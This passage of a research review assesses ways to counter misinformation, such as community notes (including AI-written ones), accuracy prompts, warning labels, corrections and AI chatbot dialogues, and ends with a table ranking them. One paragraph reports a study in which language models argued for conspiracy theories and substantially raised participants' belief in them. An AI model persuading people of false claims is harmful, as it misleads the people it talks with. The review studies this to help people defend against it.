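In the first two rows, AI and people often wrote notes on different posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for the human notes), which lowered their scores. But individual ratings favoured the AI notes, by about 10 percentage points among raters in the political centre and by almost nothing among right-leaning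 raters. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher.

Notes that people and AI revise together have worked less well so far. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that volunteers' suggestions improved AI drafts, but X showed only 1.8% of these collaborative notes. The notes received few ratings and took longer to reach a verdict. They did extend coverage, since 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note.

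Ratings are now the main shortage. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already shown. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have led to about 36,000 more being published. Notes that X did publish would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier, a small gain when the usual delay is 15 hours or more.

### Meta's version

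In 2025, Meta replaced its US fact-checking programme with a community notes system based on X's. It publishes about 240 notes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. On Instagram, only 3.0% of the posts AFP had debunked carried a note. Meta says the new system labels twice as many posts a day as the old programme did and needs time to establish itself.

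All these figures measure coverage. Researchers used rejected notes and ratings to estimate the effects of notes on X. Meta publishes neither, only a daily selection of successful notes, so outsiders cannot yet repeat those studies on its platforms.

### Getting people to share less

Someone who sees a context note may decide not to repost a claim but still believe it. Accuracy prompts are short messages that remind people to consider whether something is true. They do not mention any particular claim, so a platform can use them before anyone has checked the facts.

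In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), Lin, Garro and colleagues randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users either to see ads prompting them to consider accuracy or not to see them. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that among people who had shared misinformation before, the ads reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% on Facebook and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. The researchers followed Facebook users for only an hour after the ad and Twitter users for days to weeks.

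Survey experiments had suggested a larger effect. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their group's experiments in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* and found that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%. The earlier simulation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues also assumed a 10% reduction in sharing, which seems too optimistic given the field trials.

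Warnings about particular claims can also reduce belief in them. Glauser describes an experiment led by Cameron Martel in which more than 14,000 Americans judged true and false headlines. Fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even people who distrusted fact-checkers became over 16% less willing to share them. But the experiment measured reactions to headlines in a survey, and people who have repeated a claim for months may be harder to persuade.

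### What remains after a correction

Even a correction that works can leave part of a false belief in place, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, partly because the correction gave them no other cause.

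Whether a correction looks successful therefore depends on which groups are compared. Suppose people who hear a false claim rate it 60 out of 100, people who also hear a correction rate it 35, and people who never heard it rate it 20. The correction removed 25 of the 40 points that the claim added, but 15 remain. Many experiments measure only one of these two differences. A correction that offers a better explanation can leave less of the false belief behind, so "the video was staged, and here is how" should work better than "the video is false".

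### Conversations with AI

Unlike a short note, a chatbot can respond to the specific reasons a believer gives. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it, while a control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

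Phelan, writing for the publisher of *Science*, reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the published dataset. *Science* issued an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data from September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The effect remained two months later, though only the first of the two experiments, with 748 people, included that follow-up. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64, a real change that would still leave them more convinced than not.

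Follow-up studies have extended the result. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. AI dialogues reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and appealing to their values had no detectable added effect. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that the method also works on much older beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 Americans within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the dialogues can counter such theories as they emerge.

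The same technique can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across 3,996 people, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the rise. Arguing against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that people wrote afterwards, but arguing for it had little effect on them. An organiser who persuades people with chatbots may therefore gain believers who do not pass the claim on.

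### Revealing that supporters were planted

A correction disputes the claim itself, while disclosure reveals that an organiser planted some of its apparent supporters. If people believed the claim because others seemed to, as in an information cascade, learning that the first supporters were planted removes their reason to believe it. Disclosure has less effect once the belief sustains itself without planted support, because most of the visible supporters are then real and know that they are.

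The available experiments mostly test warnings given before or during exposure. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross found in 2020 that labelling videos from RT as Russian state media could counteract their effect on American viewers, but only if the label was hard to miss. In a German experiment, Thomas Zerback and colleagues warned people about pro-Russian astroturfing comments before showing them examples. Refuting the comments' specific arguments in advance protected readers, but a general warning did not. The protection from the specific refutations had disappeared two weeks later. Neither experiment tested people who had already accepted a claim and were spreading it.

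Disclosure can also spread a claim to new people, as Bolivia's denial of the La Paz water rumour may have done, and it can make people too suspicious. Harry Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that people who had looked at examples of social bots overestimated how common bots were. The posts about the Yandex strikes suggest that people readily accept that their opponents are fake.

That suspicion can damage genuine movements. As in the critical-mass example, adoption can collapse if too many real adopters look fake, whether they support a false rumour or a justified protest. Naming the accounts and estimating their share of the discussion probably does less harm than warning that bots are everywhere, because it gives readers less reason to doubt everyone else.

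### Which measures can still work late

No study has followed a planted claim past its handoff and then tested these measures on it. The table therefore ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they change what real people share or believe, strongest first.

| Measure | Best evidence | Effect | Does it need action within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | Randomised trials on Facebook and Twitter | 2.6% to 6.3% less misinformation from past sharers | No, they can run all the time |
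| Context notes | Comparisons of real posts on X | 46% to 62% less spread after the note | Yes |
| AI dialogues | Randomised experiments with believers | About 20% less belief, lasting two months | No |
| Warning labels | A randomised survey experiment | 28% less belief, 25% less willingness to share | Yes, before most people see the post |
| Disclosure of planted supporters | A few experiments on warnings and labels | Unknown after a handoff | Yes, ideally before the handoff |

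Measures backed by strong evidence can still have small effects. If prompts worked on everyone as well as they did in the Twitter trial, and every post also got a note at the usual late stage, R would fall from 1.2 to about 1.02, and the claim would keep spreading. Adding the notes a few hours earlier could bring R below 1.

AI dialogues can be used after a belief has spread because they address what people already believe, but each person has to agree to take part. If 5% of believers did so and their belief fell by 20%, average belief among all believers would fall by only 1%.
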